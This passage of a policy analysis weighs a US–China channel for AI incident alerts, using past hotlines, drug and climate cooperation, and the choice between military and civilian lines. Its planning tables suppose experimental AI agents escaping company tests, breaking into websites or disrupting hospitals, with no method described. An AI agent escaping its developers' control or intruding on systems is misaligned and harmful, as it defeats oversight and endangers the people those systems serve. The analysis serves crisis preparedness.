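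The US government then restricted access much more widely. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against dangerous requests. Three days later the Commerce Department sent the company a private letter restricting foreign access, and Anthropic took the model offline for everyone. According to Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, the restriction apparently came from a fear that users could get around the safeguards and a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. By mid-July Washington had lifted the restriction on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users.

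The June order applied to other countries as well as China. Alongside his account, Schneider published a complaint that Canadians could not use the models while chips could still reach China through loopholes. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that such unpredictable and protectionist policy obstructs emergency backchannels and other international cooperation on AI risks.

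The restrictions look more threatening to Beijing. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Chinese officials fear someone will use Mythos against their country and ask why Anthropic denies it to China even for normal purposes. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that access could help Chinese institutions defend themselves, but they would still leave it out of the talks because they agree with Triolo that the idea is "politically radioactive" in Washington.

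An alert line can work without settling this dispute. American officials could warn a Chinese hospital about a flaw without giving China the model that found it. Once the hospital knew where the flaw was, its own engineers could test for it, even though Beijing might object that it cannot check such warnings without the model. The risk is that Chinese negotiators will ask for access to such models while the line's working rules are still being negotiated, and that Washington, which sees access as a security matter, will then distrust the whole channel.

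### Chinese fears of containment

Many Chinese commentators see American technology policy as a long campaign to hold their country back. Guancha's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, dates the campaign from the first Trump administration's restrictions on Huawei. An American proposal to make AI safer can therefore look like one more restriction. At an AI conference in Shanghai in July, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, but he also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others, as Thorbecke quotes him.

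A more hostile version came on 30 August from Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV that often signals official thinking. The account attacked Anthropic for overreach and surveillance. According to Bloomberg, it also said that the United States must prove that American companies face the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits before any "substantive" talks. It accused Washington of trying to make China accept an order partly defined by those companies.

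The conditions that Bloomberg reported concern the regulation of American developers and do not mention chips. Beijing did not insist on them, and less than four weeks later it agreed to the channel and the AI dialogue, although no federal law required American companies even to report incidents. Beijing may have thought the conditions unnecessary for an alert line and an exchange of views, or the post may have been meant only to improve Beijing's bargaining position before the summit.

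One of Yuyuan Tantian's demands does matter for the channel. It wanted all the parties to draw the line between real security threats and ordinary technological competition together. The notification threshold will have to make a similar distinction, and Chinese officials are more likely to use a threshold they helped write. Washington can let them help without conceding anything on chips.

### Where Chinese scholars differ

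Chinese specialists differ on what they want from AI talks. *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of five essays from Tsinghua, contains several views on how far cooperation should go and how much it depends on better relations.

Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, proposes the broadest programme. He wants the two countries to work together on shared risks, jobs, climate and public health, partly to bring some cooperation into a competitive relationship. Qi Haotian of Peking University is more cautious. On military AI, he doubts that recognising a common danger is enough to overcome suspicion. He would limit any crisis channel to establishing whether a dangerous anomaly is real and how far it has spread, and would not use it to assign blame while events are unfolding.

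Dong Ting, another Tsinghua researcher, is mainly concerned with fake videos and other disinformation. She wants an arrangement that gives both governments a few hours to check what has happened before they respond, and says neither would have to set aside existing disputes. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University is more interested in how the two countries develop AI, and argues that the United States concentrates on building ever more capable models while China puts more effort into spreading AI through its economy. If he is right, McGuire may overestimate how much a longer American lead at the frontier would frighten Beijing.

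None of the five essays includes a request for looser chip controls in return for a crisis channel. The essayists are academics, some of whom meet American experts regularly, and Chinese trade negotiators may take a harder line. But the essays show that a Chinese case for the channel need not depend on a concession on chips.

Xiao comes closest to setting a condition. In her August article, she suggests starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies. She says official talks would go better if governments avoided new sanctions or technology restrictions just before them. She also criticises Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda.

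Her advice on timing would concede much less than Mallaby's trade, since it would leave every existing control in place. Washington ignored it when it issued the November chip rule. But if American officials adopted it as a fixed rule, every AI meeting would become a reason to delay a chip measure, and Beijing could gain by scheduling more meetings. The advice also suits occasional talks better than an alert line, which has to work every day, including the day a new restriction comes out.

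## How other safety channels fared when relations worsened

China has cut off several channels for handling shared dangers because of unrelated disputes, and it reopened one only when Washington lifted a trade restriction. Washington and Moscow, by contrast, kept a crisis line open through decades of hostility, including an American grain embargo.

### Climate talks, 2021–2022

American officials hoped to keep climate cooperation separate from their other disputes with China. On 1 September 2021, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told the US climate envoy, John Kerry, that the Americans wanted climate to be an oasis, but an oasis in a desert would sooner or later dry up. Ten weeks later, the two governments still issued a joint declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow. The declaration included plans for a working group that would meet regularly.

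Wang's warning came true the next summer, after Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. On 5 August 2022, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced eight countermeasures. It cancelled three sets of military meetings and suspended cooperation in five civilian fields: returning illegal immigrants, legal assistance in criminal cases, transnational crime, drugs and climate. The Diplomat's *China Suspends Military Dialogues, Climate Change Talks With US* (2022) concluded that Beijing had picked the subjects the Biden administration cared about most. That choice would make sense if Beijing wanted leverage.

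Biden and Xi agreed to restart the climate talks when they met in Bali on 14 November 2022. The break had lasted just over three months, and neither country is known to have made a concession to end it. A pause of that length was tolerable for negotiators working on emissions targets for the 2030s, but an alert line closed for three months might be unavailable when an incident occurred.

The talks later faded for a different reason. President Trump ordered the United States out of the Paris climate agreement in January 2025, and his administration had little interest in continuing the talks.

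### Drug enforcement and the police laboratory, 2020–2023

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that has killed hundreds of thousands of Americans. China used to be the main source of the finished drug. In 2019 it placed all fentanyl-related substances under control, which almost ended direct shipments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026). Criminal groups, mostly in Mexico, now make the drug from precursor chemicals bought largely from China. American agencies therefore want their Chinese counterparts to pass on leads, watch chemical exports and arrest suppliers.

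The two countries had exchanged drug intelligence since 2002, but their cooperation weakened two years before Pelosi's trip. In May 2020 the US Commerce Department announced that it would put the Institute of Forensic Science, a police laboratory, on its Entity List, citing abuses against the Uyghur minority. The listing took effect on 5 June and cut the laboratory off from most American goods. The laboratory belongs to the Ministry of Public Security, which also runs China's drug enforcement and whose help Washington wanted. The Congressional Research Service (2023) reported that China then appeared to back away from further cooperation.

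China also stopped reporting incidents to a shared database. The International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors compliance with the UN drug treaties, runs IONICS, a system governments use to tell one another about suspicious shipments in real time. China resumed reporting in early November 2023, for the first time in nearly three years, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Continues Progress on Fight Against Global Illicit Drug Trafficking* (2023). Its earlier reports must have ended around the turn of 2021, about a year and a half before Beijing formally suspended any cooperation.

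The reason is uncertain, and the pandemic may have contributed. But this is the closest precedent for how the AI incident channel could fail quietly. Nobody had to announce a suspension, and foreign officials who received no reports could not tell whether their Chinese colleagues had seen nothing suspicious or had stopped reporting what they saw.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 24 July 2023 that, after the formal suspension of August 2022, Chinese officials wanted the laboratory taken off the list before joint work could restart. Members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023) quoted the report in a letter to the Secretaries of State and Commerce and complained that China was linking unrelated issues. The issues were not entirely unrelated, however, because Chinese officials had argued that the listing also hampered their testing for fentanyl. That would make this a partly substantive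 linkage in Haas's sense.

Biden and Xi announced the resumption in California on 15 November 2023, after a break of just over 15 months. The United States removed the laboratory from the Entity List the next day. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List Removal* (2023) does not mention drugs and refers only to a review by a committee of government departments, which must agree unanimously to any removal. Its docket number begins with 231114, which suggests that officials had the rule ready by 14 November, the day before the leaders met.

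American officials explained the decision openly. State Department spokesman Matt Miller called the listing "a barrier to achieving cooperation" and said removal was appropriate given the steps China was willing to take (Ching 2023, *US Lifts Sanctions on Chinese Institute to Seek Fentanyl Cooperation*). Matthew Axelrod, a senior Commerce official, later told a House subcommittee that the listing had impeded efforts to get China's help, according to the South China Morning Post's *China ‘not willing’ to cooperate on fentanyl crisis until institute was removed*.

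This was clearly a concession made to open a channel. The Chinese demand over the laboratory reached the press almost four months before Washington met it, and American officials confirmed the reason within a day. If Beijing had demanded a similar concession for the AI channel in the 2026 talks, the demand would probably have been leaked or admitted by now.

### What Washington got for the laboratory

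China warned its companies against illicit trade in precursors and began acting against suppliers, some of which stopped operating. The two governments launched a Counternarcotics Working Group on 30 January 2024. The American delegation came from five departments and offices, including Justice and the Treasury, according to Biden's *Readout of the U.S.-PRC Bilateral Counternarcotics Working Group Inaugural Meeting* (2024).

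Republicans in Congress thought the administration had conceded too much. The South China Morning Post reported that Representative Cory Mills called the deal a "dangerous precedent" and asked whether Washington would next take the telecoms company Huawei off the list in return for help on climate change. Axelrod replied that China had taken concrete action but admitted it was too early to measure results.

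US deaths from synthetic opioids fell from 77,695 in the 12 months ending in June 2023 to about 37,393 in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. In testimony to Congress, Liu (2026) cited a *Science* article arguing that the decline was consistent with a shortage of illicit fentanyl, possibly linked to Chinese controls on precursors. The November 2023 exchange cannot explain the whole decline, because the 12-month total had peaked that June, when the cooperation was still suspended.

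Mills's fear of further demands is hard to test. Beijing did not suspend counternarcotics cooperation again in the next two years, although Washington soon gave it a much stronger reason to do so.

### The fentanyl tariffs, 2025–2026

This time Washington linked cooperation on drugs to trade. On 1 February 2025 President Trump imposed an extra 10% tariff on Chinese goods, saying Beijing had failed to stop the flow of opioids, and in March he doubled it. A senior Chinese official accused the United States of using fentanyl as a bargaining chip to "blackmail" China, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China says US has undermined fentanyl cooperation by imposing tariffs* (2025). In April the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the tariffs had disrupted the two countries' dialogue on drugs, as Wang (2025) reported in *Beijing hits out at 'fentanyl tariffs' from Washington*.

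The fentanyl talks continued even as other tariffs raised duties on many Chinese goods to 145% or more, according to the Financial Express' *US-China fentanyl talks hang by thread amid trade war*. American negotiators accused the Chinese side of bad faith, and the Chinese embassy said Washington had to revoke the tariffs if it truly wanted to solve the problem.

Beijing had suspended drug-control cooperation in 2022 over an unrelated visit, but it kept talking under Trump's tariffs, which were explicitly about drugs. One likely reason is that a suspension would have confirmed his stated case for the tariffs, while progress on drugs was the obvious way to get them lifted. Linking drug control to trade may therefore have helped keep the channel open, as some of the theory predicts, but it had the drawback of making drug control a matter for trade negotiators.

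In June 2025 China placed two important fentanyl precursors under control, days after its public security minister met the US ambassador. Free Malaysia Today's *China takes action on key US fentanyl demands* (2025) reports that the move raised hopes of an end to the tariff, while China's foreign ministry called it an "independent measure" in line with the UN drug convention. Both descriptions could be accurate, because the step completed China's existing international obligations but officials could still choose a useful moment to take it.

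The later exchange of a tariff cut for drug-control cooperation was explicit. Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October, and on 4 November Trump signed an order that halved the tariff to 10%. The White House's *Modifying Duties Addressing the Synthetic Opioid Supply Chain* (2025) states that Washington made the cut "in light of" China's promise to stop shipping some chemicals to North America and strictly control others. It directs the Secretary of Homeland Security to monitor compliance and allows the president to change the terms if China does not keep that promise. That month China restricted exports of 13 drug precursors to North America.

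The US Supreme Court struck down the fentanyl tariff in February 2026. The Spokesman-Review's *China restricts chemical exports to U.S. in fentanyl crackdown* still described a 10% fentanyl tariff as in force in May, but the Congressional Research Service confirmed in October that the ruling covered the fentanyl duties on Chinese products.

China kept tightening its rules after Washington lost this leverage. It added three chemicals in May and two more on 22 September, bringing the total to 18, according to Fortune's *China tightens controls on fentanyl-making chemicals shipped to the U.S* (2026). However, both steps coincided with summits, and Chinese officials may have saved them for those meetings to improve the mood or to earn goodwill on tariffs and chips.

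Police cooperation proceeded on its own schedule. China's drug bureau has kept up routine hotline contact with American agencies since 2024, and the two sides have exchanged more than 100 leads, according to Yang's *China, US cut off drug trafficking route* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026) describes a case in which American officials passed on two names in early May 2026, and Chinese police linked them to an existing investigation and arrested 21 people in mid-August. An AI incident office would need to build up this kind of low-level exchange.

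Even so, formal cooperation is limited. The intelligence group set up in 2002 held its 11th meeting in February 2026, an average of about one every two years. Its previous meeting was in Shanghai in November 2024, according to the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA)'s *Tenth Bilateral Drug Intelligence Working Group in Shanghai, China* (2024). The group therefore did not meet during the tariff war, although the 15-month gap was shorter than its average. The DEA also closed its offices in Shanghai and Guangzhou in 2024, just as cooperation was recovering, reportedly to save resources.

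### Arms control and cyber talks with China

China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States after one round. Officials had met in Washington in November 2023 for the first such talks in almost five years. On 17 July 2024 China's foreign ministry said it would not discuss another round because American arms sales to Taiwan had ruined the political atmosphere. The talks had not resumed when Biden left office six months later. Washington wanted to know more about China's growing nuclear force, whereas Beijing, with far fewer warheads, had less to gain from sharing information.

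But China still gave some nuclear warnings. The Pentagon said it received notice before China test-fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. Two months later, the two countries made the Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Chinese officials seem to have distinguished between general talks about their arsenal, which they could withhold in protest, and a short message that made an accident less likely.

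Talks on hacking have broken down twice. In May 2014, China suspended a joint working group on cyber issues after the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for stealing trade secrets, and it did not revive the group. In the summer of 2015, the Obama administration prepared sanctions on Chinese companies that had profited from such theft, and Xi sent his security chief to Washington to negotiate shortly before his state visit. On 25 September 2015, the two presidents announced that neither government would steal commercial secrets to benefit its companies. They also agreed to hold regular ministerial meetings on cybercrime and to set up a hotline for use when either side's requests for help stalled.

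Obama held back the sanctions. The pressure had produced an agreement, but neither government did much to maintain it. Officials held three ministerial meetings by the end of 2016. The first Trump administration replaced them with a broader dialogue on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which met in October 2017 and is not known to have met since. By late 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. Neither government is known to have used the hotline to settle a serious case, and neither is known to have announced its closure. The hotline appears to have fallen out of use as the trade war began and American attention shifted to other issues.

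The agreement may also have received too much credit in its first year. The American security company FireEye found fewer intrusions by Chinese groups, but it said the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met.

### The Moscow hotline

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, messages between the American and Soviet leaders could take hours to arrive. The two countries signed a memorandum in Geneva on 20 June 1963 to create a direct link, which opened on 30 August. It carried typed text, although it is popularly pictured as a red telephone, and operators sent test messages around the clock to make sure it worked.

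One early use of the hotline resembles what an AI alert is supposed to do. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft leaving an American carrier were going to help the ship, so that the Soviet fleet nearby would not think they were attacking Egypt.

The hotline also survived a trade dispute. In January 1980 President Jimmy Carter restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union to punish it for invading Afghanistan. Neither government closed the line in the years of poor relations that followed, and in 1984 they agreed to add equipment for sending maps and documents. Because Carter's embargo hit an import that the Soviet Union badly needed, the hotline's survival is stronger evidence that crisis communication can be kept apart from trade than anything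 in the US–China record.

### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers and New START

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers handle routine notices under an agreement of 15 September 1987, whereas the hotline was for leaders in an emergency. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Ministry of Defence. Since 1988 a separate agreement has required each country to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile. In 2013 Washington and Moscow agreed to use the centres for serious cyber incidents as well. Obama used that arrangement in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the American election, so the centres can evidently carry accusations as well as technical notices.

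The war in Ukraine disrupted the centres' ordinary work. The 2010 New START treaty limited long-range nuclear weapons and required inspections, data exchanges and frequent notices about the locations of missiles and launchers. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, blaming American support for Ukraine. It stopped sending the treaty's data and notices, and the United States began withholding most of its own that June.

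The United States and Russia both said they would keep notifying each other of missile launches under their 1988 agreement. On 21 November 2024, Russia fired a new type of missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. It alerted Washington about half an hour earlier through the nuclear risk reduction centre, although the Kremlin said it had no obligation to do so. Neither government wanted Washington to mistake the launch for the start of a nuclear attack.

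New START expired on 5 February 2026, but the 1988 agreement requiring the United States and Russia to notify each other of ballistic missile launches remains in force. Whether both countries were still doing so in late 2026 is unconfirmed.

### Why some channels lasted

The third column in the table is a judgement based on each country's situation, since neither government publishes how much it values a channel.

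| Channel and what tested it | What happened | Did both sides need it about equally? | Regular use | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China climate talks; Taiwan visit, 2022 | Suspended for 3 months; leaders' meeting restored them | Roughly | Periodic meetings | Joint declaration |
| US–China drug work; sanctions on laboratory, 2020, and Taiwan visit, 2022 | Suspended for 15 months; end of the sanctions restored it | No, the US needed it more | Some | Arrangements between agencies |
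| US–China drug work; tariffs, 2025 | Continued; new chemical controls exchanged for a tariff cut | No, but China wanted the tariff lifted | Yes | Arrangements between agencies |
| US–China arms control talks; Taiwan arms sales, 2024 | Suspended; not restored by January 2025 | No, the US wanted them more | No | Consultations |
| US–China cyber dialogue and hotline of 2015; worsening relations from 2017 | Lapsed; no known meeting since October 2017 | No, the US wanted them more | Little | Leaders' undertaking |
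| Moscow hotline; Afghanistan and grain embargo, 1980 | Stayed open | Yes | Constant testing | Signed memorandum |
| US–Russian missile launch notices; war in Ukraine | Continued at least until late 2024 | Yes | Yes | Signed agreement |
| New START data and notices; war in Ukraine | Suspended in 2023; treaty expired in 2026 | Less so by 2023 | Yes | Ratified treaty |

McGuire attributes the 1963 hotline to fear after a near-disaster. The date fits well, but people had been proposing such a link for years before the missile crisis, and that fear cannot explain why officials were still improving the line two decades later. No single scare of that kind preceded the 1987 centres either. A shock seems to help governments finish an agreement they already had reasons to want.

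A stronger legal basis did not always protect a channel. Russia stopped carrying out New START, a ratified treaty with no provision for suspension, while the launch notices continued under a more modest agreement. Regular use did not always protect a channel either. New START's notices stopped after the same staff had sent them over the same equipment for 12 years, and Beijing cut off intelligence sharing between American and Chinese drug investigators after two decades.

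The table better fits the idea that a channel survives when both governments need it equally. Climate and drug cooperation are useful to compare because China suspended both on the same day and for the same reason. Climate cooperation resumed after three months with no known concession, whereas drug cooperation took 15 months and required one. Mounting American deaths had made it obvious that Washington was more anxious to restart the drug work. Beijing also had an older grievance over the laboratory, so need was not the only difference. The explanation also becomes circular if a channel's survival is taken as proof that both sides needed it.

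The Russian notices help with that problem because the same pair of offices handled both launch notices and data about missile bases during the same war, and only the launch notices continued. Data about missile bases mainly helps the government that receives it, whereas a launch notice also protects the sender, who does not want anyone to retaliate against a test. A short message that an escaped AI agent was not acting on government orders would protect its sender in the same way. A detailed account of how the agent got through a hospital's defences would be more like the missile data, and easier to withhold in a quarrel.

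The choice of ministry made little visible difference. In August 2022, China cancelled or suspended channels run by military, police, immigration and climate officials. Russia's defence ministry issued launch notices during a war. None of these channels belonged to a finance or trade official, so they offer no direct guide to how an AI channel would fare under Bessent and He. The drug talks came closest to that position in 2025, when they survived by becoming part of a trade bargain.

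Eight episodes are too few to show which explanation is right. Most of the durable arrangements were between Washington and Moscow, and most of the broken ones were between Washington and Beijing, so any difference between those relationships could account for the pattern. The ability to destroy each other within an hour gave Washington and Moscow a reason to keep talking that no AI incident has yet provided. Famous hotlines also get more attention than obscure ones that stopped working without an announcement, so these eight may not be representative.

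China suspended channels over Taiwan in both 2022 and 2024, and none of the formal suspensions covered here was a response to a tariff or chip rule. The closest trade-related case is China's quiet retreat from drug cooperation after the 2020 Entity List decision. The delayed arms package for Taiwan may therefore threaten a working AI incident channel more than the end of the trade truce would.

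## What changes when the channel is kept apart from the military

Beijing has repeatedly cut off military contact with Washington over Taiwan but maintained it during disputes over tariffs and chips. An AI incident channel run by trade officials might instead stay open during disputes over Taiwan and be cut off during those over tariffs and chips. By choosing who runs the channel, the two governments also choose which kind of dispute is most likely to interrupt it.

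### The lines that already exist

The two countries have two telephone links for emergencies and several regular meetings about dangerous encounters.

| Line | Who uses it | Start | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' link | The two presidents | 1998 | The presidents first used it in May 1998, after India's nuclear tests. A year later Jiang Zemin did not take Bill Clinton's calls for days after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade |
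| Maritime consultations | Naval and air officers | 1998 | China cancelled them in August 2022; officers met again from 2024, most recently in November 2026 |
| Defense Telephone Link | Defence ministers and senior officers | 2008 | China declined a call during the balloon affair of February 2023 |
| Crisis communications working group | Mid-level defence officials | 2020 | Officials last met on 2–3 November 2026 |
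| Theatre commanders' talks | The head of US Indo-Pacific Command and a Chinese regional commander | First call in 2024 | The next known talks took place in Canada in 2026, two years later |

The maritime consultations are the oldest confidence-building arrangement between the two militaries, according to World Journal. Generals or admirals meet once a year, and working groups meet in between. They review how well ships and aircraft have followed the agreed rules for encounters.

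The telephone links have done badly in emergencies. The leaders' link was already in place, though the defence link was not, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island on 1 April 2001. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on Hainan, where China held its crew of 24 for 11 days. For hours Chinese officials did not take calls from the US ambassador, a retired admiral who had commanded American forces in the Pacific.

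By February 2023 the defence link had been running for almost 15 years. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a secure call with his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but China declined. Kurt Campbell, then the White House coordinator for Asia, had complained in 2021 that the few times Americans had tried the hotline, it had rung for hours in an empty room.

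The balloon affair happened during a longer break in military contact. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* says Beijing suspended the hotline in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The countermeasures China published at the time named three sets of military meetings and no telephone link. However, senior Chinese officers also stopped taking most American calls. The presidents agreed to restore contact in November 2023. If AI alerts had depended on senior officers answering the phone, they might have gone unanswered for about 15 of the 52 months from August 2022 to November 2026 (29%).

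### Why Beijing stops answering

Taiwan is the most common reason China suspends military talks with the United States. China suspended military exchanges in October 2008 and again in January 2010 because Washington had announced arms sales to the island. In November 2024 its defence minister, Dong Jun, declined to meet US defence secretary Lloyd Austin in Laos, which Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, called the first breakdown in a year. China's defence ministry blamed American support for Taiwan. It holds that Washington cannot arm Taiwan and expect normal relations with the military those arms are meant to stop. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons came that week, so Beijing's protest did not extend to all talks about military danger.

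Chinese officers also object to the purpose of the lines. They see American patrols near China's coast as the cause of dangerous encounters, and a line that makes collisions less likely also makes the patrols less risky for Washington. General Li Shangfu, then defence minister, told a security conference in Singapore in June 2023 that foreign warships and aircraft could best avoid accidents by staying away.

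The United States sanctioned Li in 2018 for buying Russian weapons, and China would not let him meet Austin while the sanctions remained. Washington did not lift them. Li lost his post in October 2023, and the two militaries resumed contact soon afterwards without that concession.

Some silences may result from how the Chinese military is controlled rather than from a decision to protest. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) answers to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. An officer on duty is unlikely to have permission to discuss a crisis with an American before the leadership has agreed on what to say. This may explain the silence in 2001 better than a deliberate refusal does, but a new phone line would not remove the need for permission.

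Washington has also suspended military contact, as Chinese officials can fairly point out. It did so after the Tiananmen killings of 1989, and it cut most exchanges after the 2001 collision. In 2018 it withdrew China's invitation to a large naval exercise in the Pacific.

None of these quarrels was about trade. The two navies held maritime consultations in Shanghai on 2–3 April 2025, just as President Trump announced steep tariffs on China and most other countries. Officers met in the same city on 18–20 November 2026 (Global Times, *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*, 2026), two days after Washington tightened its chip rules.

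*Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives one reason military talks might hold up better than others. It calls military AI the most tractable AI issue between the two governments because both want to avoid unintended escalation, whereas their companies compete for markets and their political systems differ over how to use the technology at home. If trade interference were the only concern, this would be a good reason to give the AI incident channel to the armed forces.

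### The military memorandum is still unsigned

The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026) reported that officials were discussing better military communication before the September summit. The summit produced a promise of a memorandum.

The two militaries had not signed it by early December, as far as published reports show. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), dated 3 December, mentions no signing. It cites a November South China Morning Post report that the two sides were still finalising the text and that differences within the US administration had slowed them down.

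The crisis communications working group met in Washington on 2–3 November. The Pentagon said the officials had discussed "additional channels" for managing crises and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), but it announced no agreement on them. The Pentagon calls the meeting annual, but China's defence ministry called it the fourth, in a statement that Xinhua published on 13 November. If the count starts with the first meeting, in October 2020, the group has met about once every two years, which gives duty officers far less practice than they need with the people at the other end.

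Beijing apparently wants to conclude the memorandum, but it is delayed because the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagree about what it should cover, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News' *防台海擦槍走火？*, which summarises the South China Morning Post's sources. A Chinese analyst quoted in the article says that the existing talks suit close encounters between ships or aircraft, but that their participants are too junior for a crisis over Taiwan or nuclear weapons. The disagreement in Washington may be about whether the memorandum should cover such crises, although the sources do not describe each department's position.

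It is also unclear who asked for the document. Kommersant's *SCMP*, a Russian summary of the same report, says China proposed it, but 1news.az's *China and the U.S. are working to prevent possible incidents* says only that the Chinese authorities mentioned it first. Neither government has said whether the text will mention AI.

Signing a new memorandum would not guarantee that anyone answers a call. The two militaries agreed in 2015 on a procedure for using the Defense Telephone Link to notify each other in a crisis, but China still declined a call from US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin in 2023. The memorandum could help more if it named duty officers, gave them permission to answer, and required test calls.

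### What Bessent said about human control

No written statement from Shenzhen contains the agreement on human control, so its scope depends on what Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC on 20 November.

His words leave that scope unclear. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Later in the interview, as The Straits Times quotes him, he spoke of "no major military operation" being launched without a human. The broad version would require a person to approve a patrol drone's change of course, while the narrow one could perhaps let the drone fire at another drone without human approval. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* points out that the governments still have to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough.

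Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, explained to VOA why such details matter. The PLA wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before an opponent does. He thinks that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. A person would still approve each decision, but might have only seconds to consider it.

The understanding goes further than the Lima statement of 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. It is also a change from February 2026, when both governments declined to sign a declaration on military AI that 35 other countries supported at a summit in Spain, according to RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026). But the understanding has no written text, so officials could later disagree about what their leaders promised. Trump and Xi also agreed in Shenzhen to draw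 up an action plan on "strategic stability", CNA reports, and that plan could put the promise in writing.

A rule on human control could discourage governments from using an alert line. Suppose a Chinese naval drone fires on an American vessel without an order. Beijing would want to say quickly that nobody had intended the attack, but that would mean admitting it had let a machine make a decision it had promised to leave to people. The two governments could reduce that deterrent by agreeing that a prompt report of a malfunction will not by itself count as a breach.

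### What a civilian line avoids

A civilian line would be less exposed to the Taiwan dispute. Beijing responded to the arms sales of 2008 and 2010 mainly by cutting military exchanges. In August 2022, however, it also suspended cooperation on climate and drug control. Civilian status therefore offers limited protection, and would probably help more in an ordinary dispute over arms sales than in a major crisis.

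US law also treats military and non-military contact with China differently. Section 1201 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2000 bars the Defence Secretary from authorising contact with the PLA that would create a national security risk through "inappropriate exposure" to any of 12 subjects, including nuclear operations, surveillance, military space operations, advanced capabilities and classified information. Congress made exceptions for search and rescue and for humanitarian work.

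The law has not stopped the two militaries from using the defence link or agreeing on rules for encounters, but it could still limit what an American officer says about an AI accident. The officer could tell a Chinese counterpart that a drone had malfunctioned, but explaining why its targeting software mistook a fishing boat for a warship might fall under several of the 12 subjects. The law does not cover a State Department official talking to a Chinese ministry, although that official would still have to protect classified information.

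Civilian offices would also have less to hide in the kind of incident that led to the channel. When a company's experimental agent breaks into a website, the case involves trade secrets and software flaws but usually no weapons, so officials on both sides could exchange the basic facts without discussing how either military uses AI.

Finally, a civilian line could open before the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department settle the scope of the memorandum, but only if the civilian negotiators, Bessent and He Lifeng, make progress.

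### What it gives up

A civilian duty officer cannot order a fleet to turn round. If an AI incident caused Chinese forces to raise their alert level, the American officer who received the message would have to find someone at the Pentagon, explain the problem and persuade that person to call a commander. Each step would take time, and details might get lost.

Rank also matters, particularly in Beijing. A technical official at China's internet regulator may understand an AI agent far better than a general does, but has no authority over the PLA and may struggle to reach someone who has. Bessent and He are senior enough to call their presidents, but they are busy, travel often and have no reason to staff their offices overnight.

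The usual argument for using military command centres is that they are staffed around the clock. China's record makes this less of an advantage, since having staff on duty does not help if none of them has permission to answer. Civilians can also work around the clock, as they already do at the State Department's nuclear risk reduction centre. The two governments could staff a civilian channel by funding and scheduling shifts, but they would find it harder to arrange access to commanders.

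The most serious loss is knowledge of what the armed forces are doing. Suppose Beijing asks whether an intrusion into a Chinese satellite company was an American operation. A civilian office could honestly say that it knew of no such operation, because nobody would have told it about a secret one. Chinese officials would know this and give the answer little weight. A senior officer might know the truth, but would have strong reasons to conceal it.

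### Which line fits which incident

The two governments could sort incidents by what has happened and who can stop it.

| Incident | Who should call first | Why | Who else needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent escapes from a company's test and disrupts a hospital | Civilian line | Technical staff can find the developer, stop the agent and help the hospital; a call from a general could make an accident look like an operation | Military duty officers, for information |
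| A criminal or terrorist group uses a model to attack a bank or seek a biological weapon | Civilian line, with police | The response is to close accounts, make arrests and warn other targets | Leaders, if many people could die |
| An AI-assisted attack has no clear author | Civilian and military lines together | The civilian office can question the laboratories, but only the armed forces know their own operations | Leaders, if either side considers retaliation |
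| Autonomous vessels or drones collide | Military line | Commanders control the forces nearby and can move them apart | Civilian rescue services, if people are in danger |
| An AI fault affects nuclear command or missile warning | Leaders' link, with the military line open alongside | Only leaders can give a reassurance of that weight, and they may have minutes | Nuclear commanders |

The collision case has a partial precedent. In December 2016 a Chinese naval vessel seized an uncrewed American underwater glider near the Philippines, in view of the US Navy ship that was about to recover it. Washington protested, the two governments talked through diplomatic and military channels, and China returned the glider five days later. Nobody was hurt, and everyone knew whose glider it was. But if two armed drone ships collided at night, commanders might not know whether one had rammed the other on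 purpose, and there would be no crew on either ship to question.

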